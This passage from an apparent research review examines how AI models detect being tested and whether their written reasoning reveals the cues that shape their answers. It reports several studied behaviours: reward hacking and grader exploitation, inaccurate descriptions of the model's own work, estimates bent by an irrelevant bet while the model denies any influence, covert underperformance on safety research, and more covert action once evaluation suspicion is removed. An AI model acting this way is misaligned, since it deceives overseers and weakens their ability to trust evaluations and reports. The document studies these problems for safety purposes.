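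peralice's small experiment fits this reading. The line that cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% did more than mention a benchmark, because it said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour". In an environment with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, that nearly gives the purpose away. A line about a benchmark that measures speed would be a good comparison.

Two other observations suggest that Fable 5.2 had become better at recognizing traps rather than more honest. It cheated close to 0% of the time on most of the trap environments in peralice's collection, and about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited unintended flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming benchmark. It also sometimes described its solutions inaccurately, claiming to have used different numbers from those in its code. peralice thinks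 that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. These results are tentative. After a comment raised doubts, peralice changed the post's title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid".

Signs of grading can also make a model behave worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did such things only when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible in its environment. Because the two cues appeared together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. But it does show that the same kind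 of cue can have opposite effects on two models, depending on what each learned to do when it was being graded.

### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

All of these experimenters looked for a cue's effect in the models' behavior. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers could save a lot of work if that reasoning listed the cues that mattered. They can test whether it does by planting a cue, checking that it affects the answer, and then looking for it in the reasoning. So far they have mostly used cues unrelated to testing.

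Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate possible but added that, because of a bet, money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In other prompts, the money would go to the good cause if the estimate was below the threshold. The bet doesn't affect the number of spots, so any systematic difference between the estimates in the two versions is a bias.

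Most of the models tested showed some bias. In one example, money would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, went down to 48 million, which it called its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed", and kept revising until it reached 36 million. Claude models often shifted their estimates this way while insisting they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models tended to say openly that they were aiming for the number that helped the good cause.

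So a model can discuss a cue at length and wrongly deny that the cue has any influence. For closed models such as Claude, Betley and colleagues had to rely mostly on summaries of the reasoning, although they examined some of the raw text. They developed many of the tasks by trying them on Claude first, so they warn against using the results to rank models.

How much a model admits also depends on where it finds the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models cues about the user's leanings and asked them questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search through the user's email. It was also either a plain summary of the user's views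 or raw material, such as browser history, from which the model had to infer them.

They then measured how often the answer followed the cue (the *cue-following rate*, CFR) and, among those answers, how often the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user's preference (the *verbalized commitment rate*, VCR). Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. The share of all answers that followed the cue without any record of the decision is then

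$$\text{unverbalized adoption} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

Suppose half of the answers follow the cue. If the reasoning mentions the cue's influence in 80% of those, the unverbalized share is 10% of all answers. If that rate drops to 20%, the unverbalized share rises to 40%, although the cue is just as influential.

All 15 models were less likely to admit following the cue when it came from a tool than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also less likely to admit it when it had to infer the user's preference from raw material. The models still noticed these cues. When Gema and colleagues showed 11 of them the cues alone, each identified the user's side more than 80% of the time. Averaged across models, answers followed the cue between 43% and 58% of the time in all four conditions.

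Asking models to be more open helped only somewhat. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool in seven models, but some of them narrowed it by becoming less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The "cue-following rate" may include cases in which the model would have taken the same side without the cue. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had not committed to a position when given the same question without the cue. Their judges were also imperfect. A second judge found a higher rate of admission for every model than the first did, but it confirmed the main differences.

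The result matters for test awareness because models usually come across signs of a test through their tools and have to interpret them for themselves. Those are the two conditions in which the 15 models recorded an influence least often. Mythos 5, for example, concluded from security certificates and a system clock that it was in a simulation. If the same is true of beliefs about tests, the written reasoning will tend to mention an announcement in the prompt and leave out an odd timestamp, even when the timestamp had more influence. Nobody has shown this in these experiments, and a model may have reasons not to mention that it is flattering a user that don't apply to mentioning a clock.

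The experiment produced one small result about tests by accident. The judge also flagged reasoning in which a model wrote that it was being evaluated, and Gema and colleagues removed those cases. They made up 2.7% of the cases with the cue in the user's message, but only 0.9% of those with the cue in a tool's output. For Kimi K2.6, the rate reached 14.1% when a plain summary appeared in the user's message. Perhaps a note about someone's politics looks more contrived in a user's message than in a search result. Or perhaps the models are equally suspicious in both cases but, as with the preferences, write less about what they find through tools.

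*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra completed about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% on matching tasks described as capabilities work. Researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary sessions, and in most of those the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. According to Marcus Williams, telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. He suggests that the model finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse them openly. The comparison shows that the framing affects performance, but it doesn't establish that the model holds this belief or what causes it.

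Another kind of experiment changes the model's reasoning instead of the cues. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes removing the parts of a model's reasoning where it recognized an evaluation. The model then acted covertly more often, which suggests that the written suspicion had made covert action less likely. The experiment therefore helps show whether the belief drives behavior, but not where the suspicion came from, because all of the cues remained in the prompt. Those cues may also have led the model to keep suspecting a test without writing it down, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect of the belief.

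### Reasons that nobody has removed

None of these studies removes from the transcript the features that a model gives as reasons for suspecting a test, then measures whether the suspicion goes down. Hsu and Arnesen changed what the agents were told about the purpose of the test, not the features that had made them suspicious. Garg and colleagues and peralice added announcements that the model was in a benchmark, which already explain why it would believe so. Gema and colleagues compared the reasoning with the influence of a cue, but they studied political and similar preferences rather than suspicion of being tested.

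Anthropic came closest in its investigation of Mythos 5. The model named its evidence, and Anthropic edited transcripts to make the situation look more clearly real. But those edits test what would have changed the model's mind. To test whether the certificates had really convinced it, an experimenter would restart the model just before it inspected them, substitute certificates from an authority it recognized, and keep the clock and the word "simulation" in the prompt unchanged. If the model still concluded that it was in a simulation, the experimenter would next put the unfamiliar certificates into a session with no other signs of a simulation, because the original prompt might have been enough by itself.

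Most of the tools for a larger study exist. An experimenter could collect a few hundred transcripts in which a model names a cue, have another model write ordinary replacements for that cue and for one of similar size that the first model did not name, and test every combination of original and replaced cues. The experimenter would need to measure suspicion in at least two ways, such as with the model's own statements and a probe, because a model might stop mentioning a test while still suspecting one.

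Such a study should also ask a second model to read each transcript and guess which cue made the first model suspicious. A correct reason, like the correct predictions in *Would this change your answer?*, doesn't have to come from self-knowledge, since almost any reader would find an address at example.com suspicious. If the second model's guesses held up as well as the first model's own reasons when the cues were removed, the experimenter would learn nothing from those reasons that a careful reader couldn't get from the transcript, even if they were all true.
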